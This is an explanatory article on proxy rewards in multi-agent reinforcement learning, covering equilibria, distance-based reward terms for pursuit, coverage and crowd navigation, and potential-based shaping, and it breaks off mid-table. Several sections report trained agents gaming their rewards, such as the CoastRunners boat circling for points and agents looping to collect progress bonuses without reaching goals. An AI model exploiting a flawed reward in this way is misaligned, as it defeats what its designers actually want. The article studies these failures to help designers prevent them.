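# Proxy rewards in multi-agent reinforcement learning: design, gaming and failure in new settings

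## What a proxy reward is when several agents learn together

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each action and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents into one environment, where they may cooperate, compete or do both. Researchers use it for robot teams, traffic control and games, among other things.

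A proxy reward is a measurable stand-in for the true objective, which is what the designer actually wants. The designer has to write the reward as a formula, but the true objective may be hard to measure, or may happen so seldom that an untrained agent almost never comes across it. Designers therefore often reward something a computer can measure at every step, such as the distance between two robots. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives the usual reason for using a proxy, which is that engineers often cannot capture exactly what they want an agent to do and fall back on "imperfect but easily measured proxies". Designing a reward is harder when several agents learn at once, because what one agent earns depends on what all the others do.

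### States, policies and returns

At each time step the environment is in some state. In a chase across a square arena, the state consists of the positions and speeds of the pursuers and the prey, plus any obstacles. Each agent chooses an action, such as a step north, and the state changes, partly by chance. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes, and the policies of all the agents together form the joint policy. An agent may observe far less than the whole state. *SCoUT* (2026), which presents a method for communication in large teams, uses a grid chase in which each pursuer sees only the 7 by 7 cells around itself. The smallest grid is 40 by 40, so a pursuer sees about 3% of it.

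Agents learn to maximise their return, which is the sum of their rewards over time. Usually the sum gives later rewards less weight: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Small, frequent rewards can therefore outweigh a large one that arrives late. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 5 that arrives after 200 steps adds only about 0.67 to the return at the start, while a reward of 1 at every step, forever, adds up to 100.

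### One world, several rewards

The standard model of several agents in one changing world is the stochastic game, or Markov game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. As *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) defines it for two players, the game consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a reward function for each player, a discount factor and a single transition rule, under which the probability of the next state depends on both players' actions. The reward functions may be identical, as in a team that shares every point, or exactly opposed, so that they always sum to zero. Game theorists call a game with no such restriction on rewards general-sum.

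Sharing a transition rule has an awkward consequence for learning. Take one pursuer, agent 1, and one prey, agent 2. The rule for the next state, T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), never changes. But the pursuer controls only a₁, so the world it faces is an average over what the prey might do:

T₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) · T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂),

where the sum runs over the prey's actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives the same formula for any number of agents. The prey's policy π₂ is part of the pursuer's world. Each time the prey learns something, π₂ changes and T₁ changes with it, although the arena is the same as before. Early in training the prey blunders about, and running straight at it works. Once the prey has learned to dodge, the same charge fails, and the pursuer's earlier experience is a poor guide.

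This is called non-stationarity. *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2025), a study of one-on-one drone chases, notes that training both sides at the same time causes it. Designers can reduce it by holding one side's policy fixed. In *SCoUT*'s chases, the prey move at random and never learn, but the pursuers still have to adapt to one another.

If every agent keeps adapting, one possible stopping point is a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. In symbols, Uᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Uᵢ(π) for every agent i and every alternative policy π′ᵢ, where Uᵢ is agent i's expected return and π₋ᵢ is the other agents' unchanged policies. Fink proved in 1964 that every discounted stochastic game with finitely many players, states and actions has at least one such equilibrium in which the policies depend only on the current state.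 Learning agents are not guaranteed to find one, however, and computer scientists suspect that no efficient method finds equilibria in games generally.

An equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects each decide whether to betray the other. In the only equilibrium, both betray and serve three years in prison, though they would serve one year each if both stayed silent. An equilibrium also depends on the rewards as the designer wrote them, so changing the rewards can change the outcome the agents reach.

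### The chase and its proxy

The Farama Foundation's *Simple Tag* is a standard small version of the chase. Three slower pursuers hunt one faster prey around two obstacles. Pursuers gain a reward of 10 for each hit, and the prey loses 10. The prey also loses reward for leaving the area, because otherwise it could run away forever.

The true objective here is a catch, and how rare catches are depends on the rules. In *SCoUT*, pursuers must occupy every open cell next to the prey and tag it. The catchers then receive a reward of 5, and nothing else is rewarded. Untrained agents will seldom surround a target by luck, so almost every early attempt scores zero and the learning algorithm has little information to distinguish better attempts from worse ones.

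Closeness to the prey can serve as a proxy because it varies at every step. *M²GRPO* (2026), on underwater robots that hunt as a team, combines the objective and the proxy in one formula. A pursuer receives a fixed 12 when it comes within the capture distance of the prey, plus −0.35 times its distance from the prey at each step. A third term penalises straying towards the boundary. At a distance of 2 units, the distance term subtracts 0.7 per step, so about 17 steps at that range cancel out the reward for a catch.

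*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar mixture. All pursuers receive a reward when one of them nets the evader, and each loses reward for being far from it. Neither side receives a reward when its opponent crashes, because that would have encouraged drones to force crashes instead of pursuing or evading. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts the same rule for a chase with a single pursuer.

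A proxy reward can change the equilibria of a game. In an invented example, two pursuers chase a faster prey and earn a proxy reward for staying close to it. A catch is worth 12 to each, but happens only if both leave the prey's tail and cut it off from opposite sides. A pursuer that leaves the tail loses 3 in closeness reward. If both cut the prey off, each ends with 9. If both trail behind it, each ends with 0, and a pursuer that tries to cut it off alone ends with −3. Both cutting off and both trailing are Nash equilibria, so pursuers that have learned to trail gain nothing by being the first to stop. If the loss in closeness reward rises from 3 to 13, each pursuer ends with −1 even after a successful catch, and both trailing is the only equilibrium.

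### Gaming, wrong goals and lost skill

When trained agents do not catch the prey, the problem may be the reward, the goal the policy learned, or the policy's competence. People often fail to distinguish these causes, though each needs a different fix.

In reward gaming, the reward is wrong and the agent exploits it. The best-known example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI trained an agent on the game and assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% higher than human players.

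In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) attribute the problem to how the task is described, not to the learning algorithm. They add that a better algorithm can make the problem worse, since it may find an exploit that a weaker one would miss. They also warn that extra rewards meant to guide learning can change which policy is best, unless they are potential-based, meaning that they equal the discounted change in some function of the state. Researchers have since defined reward gaming formally, but the everyday sense is enough to recognise it, namely that the proxy goes up and the true objective does not.

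Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward is 10 for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then placed it at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in training, and the agent had learned to go right. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

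Langosco and colleagues call "go right" a proxy too, but it differs from a proxy reward in that nobody wrote it down. Their formal definition of the failure requires that the agent's reward in the new setting is low, and that its behaviour there is more probable under a model of agents pursuing some goal than under a model of policies with no goal. The second requirement excludes aimless behaviour. They say the failure can occur only if training is varied enough for the agent to acquire real skill, and if some other goal coincides with the intended one in training but diverges from it later. A chase could easily meet both conditions. If the prey always runs to the north-east corner during training, pursuers may learn to race to that corner.

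The simplest failure is loss of skill, which Langosco and colleagues call a failure of capability generalisation. In CoinRun, the agent dies or gets stuck, so it reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. In the arena, pursuers trained on open ground might get stuck against the first wall they meet. Langosco and colleagues argue that pursuing the wrong goal may be more dangerous than losing skill, because a capable agent can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent one risks only accidents.

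In a chase with a closeness reward, the failures would look like this:

| Failure | During training | In a new setting |
|---|---|---|
| Reward gaming | Closeness high, catches few | No new setting needed |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Closeness high, catches frequent | Skilful movement to the wrong place |
| Loss of skill | Closeness high, catches frequent | Collisions, stalling, wandering |

One case does not fit neatly into any single row. If pursuers train in an open arena, where getting close to the prey leads to catches, and then meet a prey behind a long wall, they may press against the wall, a short straight-line distance from the prey, and never reach it. They are still doing what the distance term rewards, even though they seem to have learned the wrong goal. The reward was flawed from the start, but the flaw did not show in the open arena. Scoring the new behaviour with the old reward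 formula helps tell the cases apart. A high score with few catches points to a flawed reward, while a low score with purposeful movement means the policy has learned some other goal.

### Retraining the agents or freezing them

Studies often mix two questions about whether a proxy reward works in a new setting. The first is whether the reward design transfers, which the designer tests by keeping the formula and its weights and training new agents in the new setting. The second is whether the policy transfers, which the designer tests by putting the trained agents in the new setting with all learning stopped.

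A new setting can affect a reward and a policy trained on it differently. *M²GRPO* set its coefficients using small trial runs, as is common. If someone doubled the width of the arena, typical distances would double as well. A pursuer that used to hover 2 units away would now hover 4 units away, and its distance penalty would cancel out the value of a catch in about 9 steps instead of 17. New agents trained in this arena would learn under a different balance of rewards, even though the formula was unchanged. Frozen agents from the smaller arena no longer learn from any reward, so the changed balance would not affect them, but they would struggle with distances and positions they had never encountered. Conversely, a policy may fail on a new map where the same reward, with retraining, produces good pursuers.

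*Equilibrium Policy Generalization* (2025) tests frozen policies. In one illustrated game, two trained pursuers caught an evader on a computer-generated dungeon map that was not used in their training. From the same starting position, pursuers that took the shortest path got stuck in a loop. One game is not enough to estimate a success rate, but it illustrates policy transfer. Such a success is not evidence of how well the reward would work for training new agents on that map.

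New settings can differ from training in the map, the number of agents or the co-players, which are the other agents that a given agent meets. Map changes include the size of the arena, its walls and its obstacles. When the number of agents changes, other things usually change too. The scenarios in *SCoUT* run from 20 pursuers and 8 prey on a 40 by 40 grid to 100 pursuers and 40 prey on a 60 by 60 grid. The ratio of pursuers to prey stays the same, but the space per pursuer falls from 80 cells to 36. If results differ between the smallest and largest scenarios, the cause could be the bigger map, the larger team or the tighter crowding.

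Changing the co-players changes the environment each agent faces, even if the arena and the number of agents stay the same, because the co-players' policies are part of T₁ in the formula above. Sometimes a policy still works against unfamiliar co-players. In *Equilibrium Policy Generalization*, an evader that had never trained against shortest-path pursuers still led them round in a loop.

Theory provides this kind of guarantee only when two agents have exactly opposed rewards. An equilibrium policy then secures a minimum expected return against any opponent. If the pursuer's reward includes a distance term and the prey's has no matching term, the two rewards don't sum to zero and the guarantee no longer holds. A pursuer in equilibrium with one prey may then do badly against another.

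## Writing a reward term from a distance

The simplest distance term multiplies one distance by one number, as in the pursuit reward of *M²GRPO*. Even then, the designer must choose whose distance to measure and to what, whether to measure it in a straight line or along a route, and whether closeness raises or lowers the reward. With several agents, the designer must also choose whether to use the sum, the mean or the minimum of their distances. Other choices are whether the term applies everywhere or only within some range, whether it has an upper or lower limit, and whether it scales with the size of the arena.

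### Whose distance to whom

The choice of points to measure distance between matters even with one pursuer and one target. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, each pursuer carries a circular net below its body, and the distance term uses the distance from the centre of the net to the evader. If distance were measured from the drone's body instead, the term would reward a pursuer most for flying into the evader, which the same reward function penalises as a collision.

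When there are several targets, a reward term can use the distance to the nearest one. *DSGN* (2026), a method for teams that watch over an area and contain intruders, uses each pursuer's distance to the closest evader in view. If several pursuers have the same closest evader, they crowd around it and leave the other evaders alone. To reduce this crowding, *DSGN* lets only a fixed number of the closest pursuers engage each evader.

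When a team has to cover several targets, it matters whether the designer starts from the targets or from the agents. The usual example is PettingZoo's *Simple Spread*, a test environment in a library from the Farama Foundation. By default, three agents must cover three landmarks on a plane without bumping into each other. Two similar formulas seem to express this:

- per landmark: −Σₖ minᵢ ‖pᵢ − lₖ‖, the distance from each landmark to its nearest agent, summed over landmarks;
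- per agent: −Σᵢ minₖ ‖pᵢ − lₖ‖, the distance from each agent to its nearest landmark, summed over agents.

Here pᵢ is the position of agent i and lₖ the position of landmark k. Put the landmarks at (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) and start all three agents at (0,0). Before any collision penalties, the scores are as follows:

| Positions of the agents | Landmarks covered | Per landmark | Per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
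| All at (0,0) | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Two at (0,0), one at (1,0) | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| One on each landmark | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The per-landmark score rises with each landmark the team covers, but the per-agent score is already at its maximum when all the agents stand on the same landmark.

PettingZoo's code uses the per-landmark version, which subtracts the distance from each landmark to its nearest agent. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* (Akella, 2025) prints the per-agent version, probably a notation error, although its experiments use PettingZoo's environment. The paper criticises some of the trained agents for each going to the nearest landmark and so covering the same ones twice, but that behaviour would be ideal under the printed formula.

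Other papers also describe this reward imprecisely. *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (2025) prints the per-landmark sum without its minus sign, which, taken literally, would reward agents for staying away from the landmarks. *Hierarchical Lead Critic based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes minimum distances "from all agents to landmarks", which fits either version. These slips don't affect experiments that run the original code, but anyone who rebuilds the task from the printed formula may train agents on a different problem.

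Collision penalties would only partly fix the per-agent version. In PettingZoo, an agent loses 1 for each other agent whose centre is less than 0.3 away. By default, its reward is half this penalty plus half the shared distance score. *From Solo to Symphony* (2025) describes the same mixture. Three agents could avoid the penalty by standing just over 0.3 apart around a single landmark. Each would be about 0.17 from it, so the distance score would be about −0.52. Covering all three landmarks would still score higher, but an agent that set off for an empty landmark one unit away would first lose reward, because halfway there it would be 0.5 from the nearest landmark rather than 0.17.

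The per-landmark version has its own weakness, because it gives no guidance to an agent that is not the nearest to any landmark. Suppose one agent stands at (0.5,0), midway between two landmarks, another stands on the third landmark at (0,1), and the last is at (−1,−1). The last agent's movements do not affect the distance score until it comes within 0.5 of one of the two uncovered landmarks. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests an extra term that would help here. The term penalises one chosen agent for its distance from the landmark whose nearest teammate is farthest away. In the example, it would encourage the last agent to head for one of the two uncovered landmarks.

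### Straight-line or path distance

Straight-line distance needs only two sets of coordinates, but it ignores walls. Path distance, also called geodesic distance, is the length of the shortest route around the obstacles. The path distance may be long for the pursuers pressed against a wall in the earlier example.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, compared reward terms based on path distance and straight-line distance, using a single agent on a 9 by 9 grid. A line of lava with one gap separated the agent from its goal, and the agent saw only a 7 by 7 patch of cells and had no memory. They trained ten agents with each reward. The success rate, averaged over training, was 0.84 with path distance, 0.45 with straight-line distance and 0.56 with no distance term. The straight-line term brought no detectable benefit, because the main difficulty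 was finding the gap and a straight line to the goal does not lead there.

Path distance did not always help. In a similar task with a wall in place of the lava and a 5 by 5 view, three of the ten agents trained with path distance never learned to reach the goal, while all ten agents trained without a distance term did. The three failed agents moved in loops, and the researchers could not establish why. They also cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues with drones flying at 9 metres per second, in which the success rate was 0% with straight-line distance and 43.75% with path distance. They caution that most of the earlier comparisons also differ in how the distance enters the reward.

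The drawback of path distance is that computing it requires a map. *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (2025), on robots navigating indoors, points out that the true map is needed only during training, because a trained agent no longer uses the reward. In those experiments, the agent failed completely without the reward term for changes in path distance. *ScanDreamer* (2026) instead computes the path on the map that a drone builds as it flies. When the drone discovers a wall that makes the remaining route longer, it loses reward at that step, so flying into a dead end and out again brings no net gain.

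A distance-based reward can partly account for walls without using a map. In *Cooperative Multi-UAV Navigation in Complex Environments via Systematic Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Su and Aouf (2026) trained pairs of drones in mazes, where a drone often has to fly away from its goal to get round a wall. A laser range sensor estimates how confined the drone is. When the goal is out of sight, the reward cancels part of the distance penalty in confined spaces and adds a small bonus.

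*Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) notes that a reward for shortening the path can discourage an agent from learning a longer route that it could travel faster. The researchers gradually removed this reward term during training, and agents that had learned to reach the goal continued to do so. In a team, the agents' shortest routes may all lead through the same doorway. A reward based on path distance accounts for walls, but it encourages the agents to queue there unless the designer adds a term for teammates.

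### Attracting and repelling

Rewarding closeness suits pursuit, meeting up and covering targets. It gives even an unskilled agent some indication of where to go, but it may lead agents to stay near a target without finishing the task. Penalising closeness suits collision avoidance and escape, and its typical side effect is too much caution or a retreat to the edges of the arena.

Many tasks need both a reward for approaching and a penalty for getting too close. *DSGN* rewards pursuers for approaching an evader from farther off and penalises them for coming dangerously close. Together, these terms favour a certain distance from the evader, which suits containment. They would work against the objective if a catch required contact.

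*Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* omits the obvious distance term for the evader, which is the pursuer's term with its sign reversed, so that evasion develops from the rewards for surviving and avoiding capture. An evader rewarded for distance might choose a far corner over a position with more escape routes. However, omitting the term gives up the guarantee against unfamiliar opponents described earlier.

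An evader can learn to fly close to the walls even without a distance term in its reward, as happened in the study of net-carrying drones. The pursuers kept away from the walls to avoid leaving the arena, and the evader quickly learned to exploit this. The designers then added a penalty near the walls that applied only to the evader. The exploit came from the pursuers' avoidance of the boundary, so changing the evader's distance term would not have revealed it.

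### Sum, mean or minimum

Adding up the agents' distances counts a metre of progress equally, whichever agent makes it. This is simple and gives every agent some guidance, but one agent's progress can hide another's lack of it. In *Cross-Modal Navigation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Li and Amato (2026) trained pairs of agents to find objects in simulated buildings and rewarded each pair for the sum of its members' reductions in distance to a target. If one agent gets 2 metres closer while the other gets 2 metres farther away as it backs out of a dead end, the sum is zero. In the largest building, agents sometimes stopped after finding the easier objects, which spared them large penalties from the distance term but left the remaining objects unfound.

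For a team of fixed size, the mean of the distances is just the sum divided by a constant. The difference matters when the team grows, which a later section covers. Measuring from the mean *position* is another matter. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) uses a task in which two players must meet at any one of four landmarks. Their shared reward is

1 − (distance from the players' midpoint to the nearest landmark) − (distance between the players).

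The last part is essential because without it the players could earn the full reward of 1 without meeting. If they stand on opposite sides of a landmark, each 1 unit away, their midpoint is on the landmark and the first distance is zero. The last part reduces their reward in this case to −1.

A minimum can serve opposite purposes, depending on what the designer measures. The minimum distance to a target reflects the agent that is closest. It suits tasks like Simple Spread, where one agent per landmark is enough, and lets the others go elsewhere. The minimum *progress* reflects the agent that is furthest behind, and is a way to make agents advance together. Su and Aouf use it in their team reward:

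r_team = c₁s − c₂δ − c₃ΔT/T + b, with s = minᵢ pᵢ.

Here pᵢ is drone i's progress towards its goal, scaled from 0 to 1, and δ is the gap between the drones. ΔT is the difference between their arrival times, T is the length of the episode, and b stands for occasional bonuses and penalties, such as a bonus when every drone arrives. The coefficients c₁, c₂ and c₃ are weights.

If one drone has made 0.9 of its progress and the other 0.3, the minimum is 0.3. If the leader then finishes, the minimum stays at 0.3, whereas the mean would rise from 0.6 to 0.65. If the slower drone instead reaches 0.4, the minimum rises by the full 0.1. The term therefore concentrates the incentive on the drone that is behind. However, a drone stuck in a corner would keep the bonus low, and its partner could do little to raise it.

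Because the drones earn c₁s at every step, they also have some incentive to linger just short of their goals, which the arrival bonuses have to outweigh. The gap penalty favours drones that stay close together, even when their goals are far apart.

Su and Aouf's complete system brought both drones to their goals in 80% of 20 test flights in one maze, compared with 50% for a version without any of its new mechanisms. They then removed three of the mechanisms one at a time, but not the synchronisation term, so their results don't measure how much that term contributed.

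### Everywhere or only inside a threshold

A reward term that applies at every distance guides an agent wherever it starts, but it also affects behaviour where distance doesn't matter. For example, a robot might detour around someone on the far side of a hall. A threshold limits the term to the range the designer cares about, but the agent learns nothing from it outside that range.

Research on robots that move through crowds often uses a threshold. Zhou, Piao and colleagues (2025), in *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance*, give the common reward as follows, where d is the smallest gap between the robot and any person during the latest time step:

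| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| The robot reaches its goal | +1 |
| Collision | −0.25 |
| 0 ≤ d < 0.2 m | −0.1 + d/2 |
| Anything else | 0 |

The penalty for closeness grows from 0 at 0.2 metres to 0.1 at contact. At 0.1 metres the robot loses 0.05 per step, so five steps at that range add up to the same penalty as a collision. But when Zhou and colleagues evaluate robots, they count any approach within 0.5 metres as discomfort. A robot that passes everyone at 0.3 metres would therefore incur no closeness penalty but score poorly on comfort.

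Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon (2026), in *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*, replace the threshold with a gradual penalty. They start from proxemics, the anthropologist Edward Hall's theory of how people use the space around them, which distinguishes intimate, personal, social and public zones. Around each simulated person they place a cost that is the sum of four bell curves, one per zone:

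φ(d) = Σₖ Aₖ exp(−(d − μₖ)² / 2σₖ²).

The curves peak at distances (μₖ) of 0, 0.45, 1 and 2.6 metres, with heights (Aₖ) of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the farther ones are wider. Together they give a cost of about 0.62 at the person's position, 0.42 at 0.45 metres, 0.22 at 1 metre and 0.05 at 2.6 metres.

The method then adds up the costs around everyone the robot can detect within 5 metres and squeezes the total at each point into the range from 0 to 1. It averages these values over the area, giving the most weight to points near the robot, to get a single cost C. At each step the robot receives −15 times the change in C, so it loses reward as it moves into people's space and regains it as it moves out. The robot also gains 10 for reaching the goal, loses 10 for a collision, and earns reward for progress towards the goal.

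The researchers added this term to two existing navigation methods, AttnGraph and MultiSoc, and tested them among 15 simulated pedestrians. In one scenario people crossed a circle, and in the other they walked along a corridor. The changes from the same methods without any term for people were:

| Scenario and method | Success rate | Closest approach | Time within 0.45 m | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
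| Circle, AttnGraph | 83% → 87% | 0.48 → 0.65 m | 11.1% → 6.6% | 11.8 → 12.6 m |
| Circle, MultiSoc | 88% → 89% | 0.48 → 0.58 m | 12.5% → 9.2% | 10.9 → 11.9 m |
| Corridor, AttnGraph | 72% → 74% | 0.16 → 0.67 m | 10.9% → 5.5% | 15.4 → 16.2 m |
| Corridor, MultiSoc | 60% → 80% | 0.19 → 0.71 m | 10.1% → 8.2% | 14.6 → 16.2 m |

The robots kept farther from people, but their paths were about 6 to 11% longer. In all four cases, robots trained with the new term also succeeded more often and kept a larger minimum distance from people than robots trained with either of two earlier rewards, one based on distance and one on relative speed. Neither earlier reward is the 0.2 metre rule above, so the trial does not directly compare the new term with that rule. A larger weight on the term kept the robots even farther away, but beyond some point they became too cautious and reached their goals less often.

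These results show that robots can learn from a gradual reward term to keep their distance without failing more often. The evidence about comfort is weaker, because the social measures come only from successful runs and no real person judged the robots' behaviour. Distance is still a proxy for comfort, although the shape of this reward term is better founded.

A sharp penalty for collisions between teammates may work better than a mild one. In the net-carrying drone study, a mild penalty for contact between pursuers made them slower to learn to spread out. The designers instead ended the episode at any such contact and subtracted 10 from the reward, as much as a catch adds.

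### Limits and scale

Without a limit, a distance term keeps growing as the agent moves away. The incentive to return stays equally strong at any range, but a single distant agent can dominate the reward. In practice, the walls of the training arena limit the term. The net-carrying drones train in an arena of 32 by 32 by 16 metres, whose longest diagonal is 48 metres, and lose 0.001 per metre. A pursuer therefore loses at most 0.048 per step for distance, slightly more than the 0.04 it loses at every step for taking time.

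*Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) shows what a clipped term may require. The agent there reaches its goal when it comes within 100 metres. On the way it can earn early rewards equal to the goal reward multiplied by

max(0, min(1, (200 − d)/100)),

where d is the distance to the goal in metres. The multiplier is 0 beyond 200 metres and 0.5 at 150 metres. An agent could collect a great deal by wandering around at 150 metres, so the designers gave the early reward only once at each location and only while the agent was getting closer. Even then, a longer route could earn slightly more than a short one. They therefore left the early rewards out of the scores they reported and counted only arrivals.

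When the term measures progress instead of distance, its effect depends on whether the designer clips gains or losses. *ScanDreamer* caps the reward for progress at three times the distance flown, plus 5 centimetres, but leaves losses uncapped. Khabibullaev and Dandekar did the reverse, giving a bonus for every reduction in straight-line distance and no penalty for moving away. None of the 20 agents they trained with this bonus learned the task. An agent could step back without penalty and earn the bonus again by stepping forward, and the trained agents moved in loops in almost every test.

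Dividing the distance by the size of the arena, or by the agent's starting distance, keeps the reward in a similar range on small and large maps. Khabibullaev and Dandekar divide by the starting distance, so the term starts every episode at −1. PettingZoo's Simple Spread and *M²GRPO* use raw distances, so the balance between the distance term and their other rewards changes with the size of the arena.

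However, scaling changes how much reward an agent earns for each metre it covers. If one agent starts 2 metres from its target and another starts 20 metres away, dividing by the starting distance means the first earns ten times as much reward per metre. With a shared reward, the team would then gain more per metre by helping the agent that started closer. Scaling is also wrong for distances with a fixed physical meaning. A person is no more comfortable with a robot 0.2 metres away in a large hall than in a small one, and a net stays the same size in a larger arena. A designer who scales the approach term may therefore need to leave the collision and capture distances in metres.

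## Rewarding changes in distance through a potential function

An agent rewarded for being close to a target receives reward at every step it stays there. Rewarding it only for getting closer may remove this incentive to linger, depending on how much reward it loses when it moves away again.

### Paying for approach but not for retreat

Suppose an agent starts 4 steps from its target and has 20 moves. The move that reaches the target earns 1 and ends the episode. Every other move earns

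r = max(0, old distance − new distance)/d₀,

where d₀ is the starting distance, here 4. A step towards the target earns 0.25 and a step away costs nothing.

An agent that walks straight to the target earns 0.25 three times and then 1, for a total of 1.75. An agent that steps forward and back for all 20 moves takes ten forward steps, so it earns 2.5 without reaching the target. An agent that can count its moves does better by stepping back and forth for 16 moves and then walking to the target, which earns 3.75.

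A short move limit hides this flaw. With a limit of 12 moves or fewer, stepping back and forth throughout earns at most 1.5, which is less than walking straight there. The two strategies earn the same with a limit of 13 or 14, and from 15 onwards stepping back and forth earns more. Even with a limit of 10, the best plan is to step back and forth for six moves and arrive on the tenth, for a total of 2.5. A designer who counted only arrivals would see the agent arrive every time and might then use the same reward with a longer limit.

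In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal.

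Klassen (2016) quotes this result in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* and simplifies it to a small example. The agent receives −1 for each move, 100 for reaching the goal, and an extra 3 for each move in the right direction. One move forward and one back give a net reward of 1. Without discounting or a time limit, the agent can eventually collect more than 100 by repeating these two moves and never reaching the goal.

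The one-sided bonus that Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested has the same weakness. They show that any loop earns half the total rise and fall in closeness along it. On their grid, moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, including turns. Repeating this loop forever earns about 2.0 after discounting, the same order of magnitude as reaching the goal. The path-planning reward in Stronger-MAS, a training method for teams of language-model agents covered in a later section, is also one-sided.

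### Charging for retreat

The remedy is to take back on retreat what the agent earned on approach. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which gives every state a number, and adds to the task reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′. Here γ is the agent's discount factor. For a walk to a target, Φ could be 1 − d/d₀, which is 0 at the starting distance and rises as the agent approaches.

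Over an episode of T moves, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)].

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The same happens to every potential except the first and the last, so the sum telescopes to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is zero where the episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't change its starting potential, so every policy's return from that start shifts by the same amount, and the best policy doesn't change.

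Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this theorem for a single agent in 1999. They also proved that no other form of extra reward has the same guarantee unless the designer knows more about the environment's dynamics and rewards.

In the 20-move example, take γ = 1 and set the potential to zero on arrival. Each forward step earns 0.25 and each backward step loses 0.25. The last step earns the arrival reward of 1 but gives back the 0.75 collected on the way, leaving 0.25. The totals are:

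| Behaviour | Task reward alone | One-sided progress reward | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the target | 1 | 1.75 | 1 |
| Back and forth for 20 moves | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Back and forth, arriving on move 20 | 1 | 3.75 | 1 |

The potential-based totals match the task reward because the starting potential is 0. Arriving early and arriving late still earn the same total, as they do under the task reward alone. With a discount factor below 1, arriving early would earn more.

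The guarantee is relative to the task reward, so if that reward is a poor proxy, potential-based shaping preserves its flaws.

### Several learners and their equilibria

With several agents, the best policy for one depends on what the others do, so the theorem must be restated. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria of a stochastic game unchanged, no matter how many of the agents receive it.

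The proof fixes the other agents' policies and applies the telescoping sum to agent i. Shaping subtracts Φ(s₀) from both sides of the inequality that defines an equilibrium, Uᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Uᵢ(π), so the inequality holds after shaping if and only if it held before. Agent i's extra reward is not added to the other agents' rewards, so their inequalities do not change.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, reports that Lu and colleagues independently reached the same result in 2011 and let each agent have its own potential. They also proved that the potential-based form is necessary for a general guarantee.

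In the invented chase from the opening section, a large enough closeness reward made trailing the prey the only equilibrium. A potential-based closeness term could not do that, because both pursuers cutting the prey off would remain an equilibrium: either one would lose the catch by changing course alone. Both trailing would also remain an equilibrium, since a pursuer that cuts the prey off alone catches nothing. This kind of shaping adds no bad equilibria, but it does not remove existing ones.

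Potential-based shaping also preserves the guarantee described earlier for two agents with opposed rewards. If only the pursuer receives a potential-based term, the two returns sum to −Φ(s₀) instead of zero. This sum doesn't depend on how either agent plays, so an equilibrium policy still guarantees a minimum return against any opponent.

Shaping may nevertheless change which equilibrium learners reach. Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this with a two-agent coordination game based on one by Craig Boutilier. At each move, both agents choose action a or b, but only agent 1's choice matters on the first move. Action b leads to a safe branch with a reward of 9. Action a leads to a second choice, where the agents receive 10 if their actions match and lose 10 if they don't. The three equilibria are the safe branch, matching on a and matching on b. Mismatching is not an equilibrium, because agent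 1 would do better to take the safe branch.

Devlin and Kudenko trained pairs of agents for 100,000 episodes, repeated each experiment 100 times and measured behaviour over the last 100 episodes:

| Extra reward | Values | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Agents matched in 72% of cases |
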